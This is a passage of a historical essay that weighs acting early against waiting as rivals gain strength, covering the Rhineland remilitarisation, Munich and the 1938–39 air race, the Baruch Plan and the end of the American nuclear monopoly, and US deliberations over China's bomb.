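A French advance might still have been worthwhile. Once its troops held the Rhineland, Germany began fortifying its western border. Belgium returned to neutrality in October 1936, which closed the other route for a French offensive, and France's eastern allies could no longer count on it to attack Germany from the west. Hitler won a referendum with an implausible 99% of the vote and, according to people who knew him well, became convinced that he was infallible. These consequences are a better argument for acting than the hope of a coup, because they actually happened.

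Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy (2007), in *The Preventive War that Never Happened*, argue that French leaders saw power shifting towards Germany and took the danger seriously, but would not move without Britain because they did not believe France could win alone. British leaders, in their account, thought Britain was weak at that moment but would be stronger in a few years through rearmament, so they preferred to wait. Britain was much like the ally still rearming in the earlier example, and France was much like the ally past its peak.

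The explanation fits the British military well, since they told ministers plainly that they were unready, but it is less convincing for British policy as a whole. A government buying time ought to regret losing a strategic position, but the Foreign Office complained chiefly that Hitler had "deprived us of the possibility of making to him a concession". Stephen Schuker's *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (1986), based on French archives, also raises doubts about the French half of the explanation. Schuker emphasises the financial crisis and the army's gloomy advice, neither of which would have disappeared if Britain had agreed to support France. Since Britain never agreed, no one can know whether Flandin would have made use of its support.

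Churchill was more hesitant in 1936 than his memoirs suggest. New America points out that no British politician of any stature, Churchill included, called for backing a French attack. On 12 March he urged Britain and France to work through the League to help France challenge the remilitarisation, which fell well short of calling for an invasion. On 6 April he predicted that a line of German forts facing France would free the main German forces to swing round through Belgium and Holland. This fairly described the German attack of 1940, but he had still not asked the government to send troops.

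## Munich and the air race, 1938–39

In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia rather than fight, but they went to war with Germany eleven months later. Defenders of the agreement argue that Britain used those months to build the fighters and radar stations that saved it in 1940, while critics argue that Germany gained more from the delay. Both sides cite solid figures, but mostly for different weapons.

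### The decision not to fight

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and Czechoslovakia was the obvious next target. About three million German speakers lived there, most of them in the Sudetenland, the mountainous border regions where the Czechs had built their fortifications. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia. Britain had no such obligation but could hardly stay out of a war between France and Germany.

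On 22 March 1938, ten days after German troops entered Austria, the British Cabinet debated what to do. The chiefs of staff had advised that nothing could save the Czech army from "a decisive defeat". *Aftermath of Munich*, Grimwood's thesis on British rearmament, calls this judgement unfounded pessimism. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had already told his sister that he had given up any idea of a guarantee to Czechoslovakia. A minority of ministers argued that if war was coming, Britain should fight before Germany grew stronger. The majority expected British air defences to be much better within two years and preferred to wait. Both groups could be right, since Germany might become stronger on land while Britain became harder to bomb.

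Hitler spent the summer of 1938 threatening to invade Czechoslovakia, and in September Chamberlain flew to Germany three times to negotiate. At Munich, on the night of 29–30 September, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that German troops would occupy the Sudetenland from 1 October. The Czech government had no part in the talks and accepted the terms because it would otherwise have had to fight alone. In March 1939 Germany occupied Bohemia and Moravia, the western part of what remained, and turned Slovakia into a satellite. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, and they declared war when Germany invaded it in September.

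### The fear of a knock-out blow

Many British ministers believed that Germany would open a war with what they called a "knock-out blow", air raids on London so heavy that they might decide the war at once. On 24 September 1938, after his second visit to Hitler, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had flown up the Thames over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had asked himself what protection the government could give the thousands of homes below, and had concluded that Britain was in no position to go to war.

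The fear of bombing went back to a few real attacks. On 13 June 1917 German bombers killed 162 people and injured 432 in a daylight raid on London, according to Alexander's history of British fighter defence, *‘Despised and Neglected’?*. The forecasts of the 1930s were for much heavier bombing. In 1934 the Royal Air Force (RAF) estimated that Germany could drop up to 150 tons of bombs a day on England if it first occupied Belgium and the Netherlands. The historian Niall Ferguson (2006) writes in *The Pity of Peace* that the estimate rose to 600 tons a day by 1936 and 700 by 1939, with perhaps 3,500 tons on the first day.

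The last figure, 3,500 tons, was out of reach for the German air force, the Luftwaffe. On 26 September 1938 it had 1,040 serviceable bombers, not counting dive-bombers, according to *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's defence (1957). Each would have had to drop more than three tons, but the two main types, the Heinkel 111 and the Dornier 17, carried at most about two tons and one ton respectively. Only 744 of the 1,171 bomber crews had finished their training.

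Distance further reduced the German air threat to Britain. Germany did not hold the Low Countries in 1938, so its bombers would have had to fly from Germany, much too far for its best fighters to escort them. An officer on the staff of the Luftwaffe's Second Air Force thought it could inflict only pinpricks on Britain. Germany had built the Luftwaffe mainly to support the army, and had to improvise the air campaign of 1940 after gaining bases on the Channel coast.

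Some later writers make the Luftwaffe look weaker than it was. The American military historian Williamson Murray, who argues in *The Case for Resistance* (2014) that the Allies should have fought in 1938, puts the Luftwaffe's readiness at barely over 50%. Collier's table for 26 September shows more than 90% of its aircraft serviceable. The figures may both be right, because Murray is describing the summer, when squadrons were struggling with new aircraft. But by the week of the crisis, most of the bombers could fly.

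British ministers also had some evidence that fighters could stop bombers. Alexander reports that fighters intercepted 83% of daylight raids on London and 46% of night raids in the RAF's 1931 exercises. A year later Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, said that "the bomber will always get through". But the exercises had used slow biplanes, and by 1938 bombers were fast enough to be much harder to intercept without early warning.

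### What Britain gained

British air defence was weak in September 1938. Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis* quotes the Air Ministry's verdict that preparedness was "not at a high level". Fighter Command could mobilise 29 squadrons, of which five had a modern fighter, the Hurricane. The Hurricanes' guns did not work above 15,000 feet, so a bomber could escape by climbing. Another five squadrons flew Gladiators, biplanes that could fight bombers but not modern fighters, and the rest had older aircraft. There were no fighters in storage to replace losses.

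| British air defence | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter squadrons ready to mobilise | 29 | 39 |
| Squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires | 5 | 26 |
| New fighters delivered in the month | 40 | 93 |
| Radar | Partial cover from the Wash to Dungeness | 20 stations working |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | 334, of which 44 modern | 695, of which 425 modern |
| Barrage balloons over London | 142 | 444 |

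The radar stations mattered as much as the aircraft. In the RAF's plan of 1923, the zone where fighters would meet the enemy began 35 miles inland, because fighters needed that long to take off and climb to 14,000 feet. The alternative was to keep fighters in the air all day, which takes many more of them. Radar detects distant aircraft from the radio waves they reflect, so the RAF could leave its fighters on the ground until it knew where the bombers were heading. In September 1938 the chain of radar stations covered only the coast from the Wash, in eastern England, to Dungeness in Kent. A year later it covered most of the country, although the equipment for detecting low-flying aircraft was not ready.

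Radar also fitted into an existing organisation. Alexander argues that British governments had been building air defences since 1922, with observers, telephone lines and a single commander for fighters and guns. He disputes the familiar story that a few innovators rescued Britain from an air force interested only in bombing. If he is right, the year after Munich was valuable partly because Britain had already been building its air defences for sixteen years.

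Until 1938 the RAF had relied mainly on bombers and deterrence by punishment. The crisis shifted the priority towards fighters and deterrence by denial. On 7 November the Cabinet approved 3,700 extra fighters, half of them to be ordered immediately, and limited new heavy bomber orders to the number needed to avoid large layoffs at the factories.

Murray argues that the delay did little to increase fighter production. He writes that the Cabinet increased fighter orders only by extending a two-year contract to three years, and that output of Hurricanes and Spitfires did not rise after Munich. *The Eve of the War* contradicts him, reporting that output of both types rose sharply from late 1938, to about a quarter above forecast. The delivery figures that Grimwood reproduces also show a rise, from 40 fighters of all types in September 1938 to 117 in March 1939 and 140 in May.

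Murray's argument is stronger if he means that Munich did not cause the increase, because much of it came from earlier decisions. Lord Swinton, air minister until May 1938, had set up "shadow factories" in which other manufacturers made aircraft, and the Air Ministry was asking the main aircraft firms to pass at least 35% of their work to smaller ones. A recession also released skilled workers from the car industry. These measures would have kept producing fighters if war had come in 1938, and the government would presumably have pushed them harder.

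Most of the new fighters arrived after the war had begun. British factories delivered about 1,000 between October 1938 and August 1939, and about 1,950 between September 1939 and June 1940, when Britain was at war but Germany had not yet attacked it in strength. In July 1940, the first month of the Battle of Britain, they delivered 496, twelve times as many as in the month of the Munich agreement. Britain therefore built up its 1940 fighter strength during the first ten months of the war as well as during the peace before it.

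### What Germany gained

France and Britain lost the Czech army, which Collier puts at some thirty divisions and Grimwood at thirty-five. Britain was then offering to send two divisions to France. Czechoslovakia would have been hard to defend for long, since Germany surrounded it on three sides after annexing Austria. But Murray points out that mountains protected it, that its army was better equipped than Poland's, and that Germany in 1938 had barely enough divisions for the campaign. He believes only a handful of divisions would have been left to face France.

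The extra year also gave Germany time to strengthen the West Wall, the fortifications it was building along the French border. This probably helped Germany less than it seems, because the French army had shown little wish to advance into the Rhineland even before it was fortified, and Murray himself doubts that the French would have attacked much in 1938.

In November 1938 the German high command reported that gaining the Sudetenland had worsened Germany's supply position for the moment, because the region needed so many raw materials and so much food from elsewhere. The large gains came in March 1939, when Germany took the Czech army's stores and the rest of the Czech arms industry. Munich made this possible, because Czechoslovakia had given up its border defences and could no longer resist.

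By Hitler's count, Germany captured 1,582 aircraft, 469 armoured vehicles, 2,175 field guns and more than a million rifles from Czechoslovakia. Grimwood writes that this was enough to equip fifteen infantry divisions. Murray gives a smaller total of four infantry divisions and all the Waffen-SS divisions that invaded France. Grimwood may be counting what Germany seized and Murray what it used, since Germany sold a large part of the weapons to Balkan countries for foreign currency.

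Both agree about the tanks. In 1938 Germany had three armoured divisions, equipped with light tanks that were already obsolete. It had six by the outbreak of war and ten when it attacked France in May 1940. Three of those ten, including Erwin Rommel's Seventh Panzer Division, used Czech tanks. The Czech factories went on making weapons for Germany, and Murray describes the best known of them, Skoda, as the last big firm still supplying the German forces in 1945.

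Germany's shortage of raw materials is perhaps Murray's best evidence. Preparing to attack Czechoslovakia while building the West Wall had strained the economy so badly that the Reich Defence Committee thought the crisis lasting past 10 October 1938 would have made "a catastrophe inevitable". Oil stocks were nearly exhausted, and Romania was about to stop its deliveries. Even after Munich, Hitler had to cut the armed forces' steel by 30% and their aluminium by 47%.

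The conquest of Bohemia and Moravia eased some of these shortages. Germany took 18,500 tons of copper and smaller stocks of lead, zinc, nickel and aluminium. It also obtained about 810,000 ounces of Czech gold from London in the summer of 1939, despite a British embargo. The pact with the Soviet Union that August helped more, because Soviet deliveries weakened the naval blockade that Britain was relying on. Murray sees little chance that Germany could have got such help in 1938.

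Germany would still have made some of its gains in an early war. Conquering Czechoslovakia by force would have given it factories and weapons, though the Czechs would probably have destroyed some of them and the German army would have used up ammunition it could not easily replace. Murray argues that the German economy could not have supported a major war in 1938, not that it would have collapsed. This is plausible, but Britain and France would have needed time and a willingness to keep fighting to benefit from that weakness.

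### Was Britain buying time?

Ripsman and Levy explain appeasement as a deliberate attempt to gain time, and their account of the Rhineland emphasises British plans to rearm first. The Cabinet discussion of 22 March supports their explanation. Speaking in private, with no need to reassure the public, the majority gave the prospect of better air defences as a reason for waiting.

But the Cabinet did not look closely at whether Britain would be better placed in a later war. Under the act-now-or-wait inequality, the case for waiting depends on this. According to Murray, Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, asked how the balance would look if Britain gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later. He asked so late in the crisis that the chiefs of staff never completed a study, and the Cabinet never discussed the answer. Grimwood refers to a hasty assessment by the chiefs that it would be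 better to fight in six to twelve months. On 23 September, a week before the agreement, the chiefs also wrote a more hopeful paper, in which they expressed confidence in the "ultimate outcome" of a war.

Ministers who wanted time could support the Munich agreement, but Chamberlain seems to have hoped there would be no later war. Grimwood argues that Chamberlain meant to prevent war rather than postpone it, and that he would have sought a settlement even if he had known the true strength of the Czech army and the limits of the Luftwaffe. On 19 March 1939, four days after German troops entered Prague, Chamberlain wrote to one of his sisters that he never accepted that war was inevitable.

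British rearmament over the following months fits this mixture of motives. If Chamberlain was delaying war to rearm, he was doing so mainly to strengthen the air force. He readily approved fighters, anti-aircraft guns and air-raid precautions, which he thought Hitler would not find threatening. He resisted a larger army until February 1939, when rumours of a German attack on the Netherlands and doubts about French support changed his mind. Conscription followed in April. The army had been facing delays of 50 to 60 weeks for machine tools, but a Ministry of Supply to organise weapons production began full work only on 1 August, a month before the war.

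Other historians give more weight to politics. In September 1938 every self-governing Dominion of the British Empire except New Zealand strongly opposed a stand against Germany, according to Grimwood. Canada, Australia and South Africa had been important suppliers of soldiers and materials in the First World War, and the British chiefs of staff were already worried about defending the empire against Japan and Italy as well as Germany. Chamberlain also needed the trade unions' cooperation for rearmament and feared that conscription would lose it.

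Opinion then changed quickly. In January 1939 the Dominions Secretary warned that the Dominions would conclude "our sun had set" if Britain did nothing about an invasion of the Netherlands. After Hitler occupied Prague, Parliament passed conscription easily, and no wave of strikes followed. This support was an advantage of waiting that counts of tanks and squadrons don't measure. A government that had gone to war over the Sudetenland would have had to persuade people who could still believe that Hitler only wanted to unite the Germans.

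Ferguson examines these diplomatic and domestic arguments and still thinks September 1938 was the best moment for a confrontation. Winston Churchill agreed, arguing that Britain and France were better prepared to fight in 1938 than in 1939 and that the Czechs were far more formidable than the Poles. Langworth, introducing a set of essays on Churchill's case, reports Michael McMenamin's claim that German conspirators would have overthrown Hitler in 1938 if Chamberlain had not signed the Munich agreement. Some German officers did plot against Hitler that autumn, and they had better reason to act than in 1936 because they expected to lose a war with Britain and France. It is impossible to know whether they would have carried out the plan, but Murray's military argument does not depend on their doing so.

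### Two battles in 1940

In the year after Munich, Britain's air defences improved but the Allies' position on land worsened relative to Germany's, so the value of the delay depended on which would be decisive first. Land warfare was decisive in May and June 1940, when Germany defeated France in six weeks. Almost a third of Germany's armoured divisions used Czech tanks, while Britain was still forming its first armoured division in France. Fighters and radar were decisive in the Battle of Britain that followed, and the RAF could use what it had gained since Munich.

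Alexander writes that Britain's defensive strategy helped it win the Battle of Britain but also contributed to the fall of France, without which there would have been no Battle of Britain. The Luftwaffe could send escorted bombers over southern England from the Channel coast, but could not have done so from Germany. For the same reason, Murray discounts the weakness of British air defence in 1938. Britain had few modern fighters, but the Luftwaffe could not have seriously tested them until the German army had beaten France.

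This argument depends on France holding out in a war that began in 1938. Murray thinks France would have had a much better chance against three divisions of light tanks than against the ten armoured divisions of 1940, which only just broke through in the Ardennes. That seems right, but France did not lose in 1940 for lack of tanks. Grimwood counts 3,000 French tanks against 2,400 German ones, and blames France's failure on having no clear strategy for using them. An earlier war would not have fixed that, although it would have given the French a slower and weaker opponent to learn from.

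Total output is also a misleading measure of who was winning the race. Germany built 5,235 aircraft in 1938 and Britain built 2,827. In 1939 they built 8,295 and 7,940. Britain had almost caught up, but more than half of the aircraft it built that year were trainers and miscellaneous types. The trainers were useful only if Britain had time to turn their pupils into pilots. In 1940 Britain was well ahead, building 15,049 aircraft to Germany's 10,247, but this did not prevent the fall of France.

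A new generation of aircraft can also weaken an air force before making it stronger, because crews have accidents and mechanics have to learn unfamiliar machines. Murray dates this difficult period to 1937–38 for Germany, 1939 for Britain and 1940 for France. When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, Britain had largely finished the change, while France was still in the middle of it. The French had two excellent new fighters, but 50–70% of the aircraft in the squadrons flying them were out of action.

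## The end of the American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1964

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American officials knew that the monopoly would end. They could try to prevent this by putting nuclear technology under international control, which meant giving up their own bombs, or by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. They proposed international control on terms that Stalin would not accept, and they decided against an attack. In the early 1960s their successors considered destroying China's nuclear plants but let China test a bomb.

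Britain and France waited in the 1930s while Germany caught up with them, and the war they feared came anyway. The United States also waited, but from a much stronger position, and the war many people predicted has not happened.

### How long the monopoly would last

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty. His reason, which he kept to himself, was that the United States and Britain were secretly buying up uranium. By December 1945 he believed that they controlled 97% of the world's output, and he did not think Soviet engineers could make do with low-grade ore.

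Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about governing technologies such as AI, and blamed secrecy for the success of Groves's estimate. Secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from arguing their case properly, while Groves could tell his critics that they did not know what he knew. President Truman got his belief in a long monopoly directly from Groves. Some of the evidence against Groves was not secret, including that the Soviet economy produced roughly fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project in a single year, so Stalin could afford his own project if he wanted one badly enough.

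Groves's mistaken forecast weakened the case for both an agreement and a war, because a government that expected to be the only one with the bomb until the 1960s had little reason to hurry into either.

### Who would give up what, and when

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, did most of the drafting because the other members knew little about atomic energy.

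The committee doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned nuclear plants, since a government could divert material to a bomb before anyone noticed. Its report, finished in March, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. This would make inspection easier, because any uranium mine under national control would be a violation regardless of its stated purpose.

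The Authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the system broke down and each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would start far ahead of the others. Los Alamos National Laboratory likens the scheme to the Geneva Protocol on poison gas because it relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. States could run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, which was supposed to make it useless for bombs. Groves and other scientists correctly objected that this would not work.

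Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005), and then presented a tougher version of the plan. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies, under the Authority's supervision.

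Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple treaty banning atomic weapons. Governments would destroy all the weapons they had within three months of the treaty taking effect, and promise not to make more.

| | The United States would give up | The Soviet Union would give up | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report | Information, then plants, and finally bombs, with no dates | Information and uranium, in stages, and the right to build a bomb | None fixed in advance |
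| Baruch Plan | Information and plants in stages, bombs last, and its veto on atomic matters | Information about its resources first, the right to build a bomb, and its veto | By the United Nations, without a veto |
| Gromyko Plan | All its bombs, within three months | The right to build a bomb | By each state under its own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected to the order of the stages in Baruch's plan. He argued to the president that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Meanwhile, as *Pravda* complained, American factories could keep making bombs. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its whole arsenal and then relied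 on courts Stalin controlled to prosecute any Soviet official who built a bomb.

Both governments faced the commitment problem Fearon describes. American leaders could not prove they would hand over the last bomb after seeing the Soviet plants, and Soviet leaders could not prove they would stop work once the American bombs were gone.

Baruch spent much of the summer arguing instead about the veto, probably the least important of the disagreements. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to back down.

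On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a refusal because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. According to the online essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

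### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. From August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, after a spy scandal and disputes over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe. By then each side was negotiating mainly so that it could blame the other.

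Better diplomacy could not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a hidden Soviet bomb programme would also have learned where all the Soviet plants were, and American bombers would have needed that information to destroy them. Stricter inspection would therefore have left the Soviet Union more vulnerable to attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe list circumstances in which control might have been possible, none of which involves different wording in the plan. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945, and his successors might have accepted a junior position in the world. The two countries might have had fewer conflicts of interest, or roughly equal forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier. Their leaders might have looked further ahead than the next decade.

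This seems right about the Baruch Plan, but it is harder to be sure about Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have had much less evidence from the Soviet side. Gromyko said that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, but he said it forty years later. The United States also never offered to stop making bombs during the talks, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. It would have given up little at first by stopping, since it had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. But a halt would have been hard to verify without letting Stalin find out how few bombs there were.

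### Who wanted to attack first

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, was a surprising advocate of preventive war. Someone who attended one of his speeches remembered him arguing that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that a war between the superpowers would follow sooner or later and be far worse than both world wars, and that the United States therefore had to attack before it was too late. At other times Russell wanted the United States only to threaten war to force the Soviet Union into a system of international control, which was a different policy because a threat might work without any fighting.

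In the 1950s Russell denied that he had ever supported preventive war. In 1959, when he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, he told a BBC interviewer that he had supported it and did not regret it. He explained that he had expected the Soviet Union to give way to the threat of war, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the American government on weapons, was blunter. According to *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary, he asked why, if the United States was going to bomb the Russians tomorrow, it should not do so today. In 1949 the military writer George Fielding Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear plants destroyed with atomic bombs. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the American defence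 department, connects such arguments with the 1930s. The reasoning was that if the democracies should have attacked Hitler while he was weak, they should attack Stalin while he had no bomb.

In the armed forces, the idea of preventive war grew out of the belief that no defence could stop every bomber, and that the safest course was therefore to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this reasoning through lectures, articles and official reports. In 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States change its definition of aggression so that it could strike an enemy who was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs and sent them to Truman to consider.

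Advocating preventive war in public was riskier than doing so in private. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended it to a newspaper in 1950 and lost his post. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, told an audience in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

These arguments are quite strong under the act-now-or-wait inequality if one accepts their premises. If a later war would be ten times as bad as one fought now, fighting now is better once the chance of the later war exceeds 10%, and Russell thought the later war was close to certain. But the early war would also have to end the threat, and the planners who studied the question could not show that it would.

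### What the bombs could do

In January 1946 a committee of military planners chose seventeen Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would need 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The total of 196 was nearly thirty times the number of bombs that existed at the end of that year. The stockpile was so secret that the planners had to guess its size, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how small it was.

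| End of year | American bombs | What planners were working on |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | About 7 | Pincher: air attack from bases in Britain, Egypt and India, perhaps followed by an invasion |
| 1947 | 13 | Broiler: a similar air campaign with fewer resources |
| 1948 | 50 | Crankshaft: attacks on industry, fuel, transport and command centres |
| 1949 | More than 100 | Harmon Report: the likely effect of bombing seventy cities |

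The air force also had too few crews and aircraft ready to deliver the bombs, and in 1946 none of the bases in its plans had the pits needed to load the bombs onto aircraft. American intelligence had located few of the Soviet nuclear plants, which were far apart. Planners knew where Moscow was, but destroying it would not necessarily have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

The Harmon Report of 1949 was the most careful estimate of what a full atomic offensive could achieve. It concluded that bombing seventy cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. The offensive would still be the only way to do serious damage quickly. That was a reason for a country already at war to use the bomb, but a poor reason to start a war, because a Soviet Union with at least 60% of its industry left could rebuild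 its nuclear programme and would have a strong motive to do so.

The Soviet army, meanwhile, would have advanced. It had 175 divisions after demobilisation, against fewer than 800,000 Western soldiers in continental Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. They roughly estimate that millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands of people, and perhaps many more, in allied countries. In effect, Stalin could already deter an attack by threatening western Europe.

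### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns against taking such recollections as a guide to policy at the time, because American war plans before 1950 aimed to win a war rather than deter one. But Truman received the proposal to redefine aggression and did not adopt it.

He had practical reasons too. Zaidi and Dafoe, relying largely on research by the historians Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, emphasise that Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Most officials also thought that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war and that they could contain it with alliances and economic aid to Europe. They saw no urgency because they expected the monopoly to last for years. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956.

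Preventive war became a popular idea only after the monopoly had ended. In February 1950, six months after the Soviet test, *Newsweek* reported that members of Congress were speculating about what had been an "almost forbidden subject". In purely military terms, it may not have been too late for such a war. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. The American advantage was greater than in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly but only seven bombs.

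Truman's advisers preferred a military buildup to a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 written mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department, recommended rapidly expanding American and allied strength, according to Teaching American History's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)*. Nitze rejected a surprise attack partly because Americans would find it repugnant and partly because it probably would not make the Soviet government surrender.

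The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that American officials considered preventive war for longer than people had assumed. The title refers to American nuclear superiority, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew, even if the United States kept adding bombs. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a private note to his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best moment. In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the government consider provoking a war soon.

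Eisenhower decided against preventive war, and by the end of the year his official policy ruled it out. He doubted that victory would be worth having. That June he asked a gathering of senior officers what they would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok that had no government and no communications. His question is a good objection to most proposals for preventive war, because their advocates tended not to consider what would follow a surrender.

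### China's bomb

Some of the same arguments were made ten years later about China, a much weaker country. China began its nuclear programme in 1955, and the Soviet Union stopped helping with it in 1959. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

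*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the US government responded to China's nuclear program. The documents show contingency plans for air attacks, approaches to Moscow about joint action, and meetings with the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan, although Bundy later dismissed the discussions of force as just talk. The National Security Archive (2001), where Burr and Richelson worked, describes how officials discussed bombing and secret paramilitary operations with the Taiwanese.

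Kennedy had no thorough study of the harm a Chinese bomb would do. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs had predicted a "marked impact" on American security without explaining what it would be. State Department officials worried more about prestige, since other Asian governments might decide that communism was winning and move closer to China. One of these officials, George McGhee, proposed helping India test a bomb before China did. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, vetoed the idea because he did not want the United States to help spread nuclear weapons.

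In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, a Nationalist invasion, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering note General Curtis LeMay, who had supported preventive war against the Soviet Union, called open force "unrealistic". He thought that China might promise under attack to stop testing and then break the promise, and that an attack without Soviet approval could easily lead to a larger war.

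The Soviet government would not give its approval. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, but the ambassador instead complained about American plans to share nuclear forces with West Germany and other allies. Premier Khrushchev was not interested either. He had quarrelled bitterly with Mao but was still trying to repair the relationship.

Robert Johnson, an Asia specialist at the State Department, finally examined the consequences of a Chinese bomb in detail. His study of October 1963 recognised its "direct military value" in deterring an attack on China, as the National Security Archive notes. But he expected the United States to face much the same problems as before, such as border wars and support for revolutionaries. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes his judgement that even long-range missiles would not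 remove the enormous American advantage. In terms of the earlier inequality, he argued that a later conflict with China would be little worse than an immediate one, so acting early would gain little.

The Diplomat's title gives him too much credit. Bundy was still attracted to force after reading the study, and President Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination, had other reasons for caution. He was campaigning for election, and the Soviet Union still would not help. On 15 September 1964 his advisers provisionally ruled out an attack, and on 16 October China tested its bomb.

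The test also showed that a raid might have gone badly. American analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium, and they had identified a plant at Baotou as the reactor that would make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had thought too small for the purpose. Bombing Baotou in 1963 would have done some damage, because the plant processed uranium, but it would not have destroyed a source of plutonium, and it would have given China a good reason to hide its remaining plants.

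### Forecasts, outcomes and luck

| Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, 1944: others could catch up within four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb after almost five |
| Groves, from late 1945: the Soviet Union would need about twenty years | It needed less than four |
| Russell, late 1940s: war between the superpowers, sooner or later | None so far |
| CIA and air force, late 1950s: several hundred Soviet long-range missiles by 1960–61 | Four |
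| CIA, 1961: more states might follow China | India tested a device in 1974 |
| Kennedy, 1963: China would be the main enemy from the late 1960s | President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972 |

Officials were too relaxed about the Soviet bomb and then far too worried about Soviet missiles. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on races that one side only imagined, argues that the second error sped up the American missile programme. No simple rule, such as always discounting the alarming forecast, would have worked in both cases.

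The forecasts of war were the least accurate. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale, and China did not use its bomb to conquer its neighbours. Waiting still had harmful consequences. The American stockpile had passed 10,000 warheads by 1959, and eastern Europe stayed under Soviet control for four decades. North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval ten months after the first Soviet atomic test, and historians disagree about how much the test had encouraged him.

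The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the danger was small. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that, after almost seventy years without nuclear use, American fears about the spread of nuclear weapons look out of proportion. But Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "between 1/3 and even". If he was right, the United States and the Soviet Union could easily have gone to war, and Russell would now seem to have predicted it.

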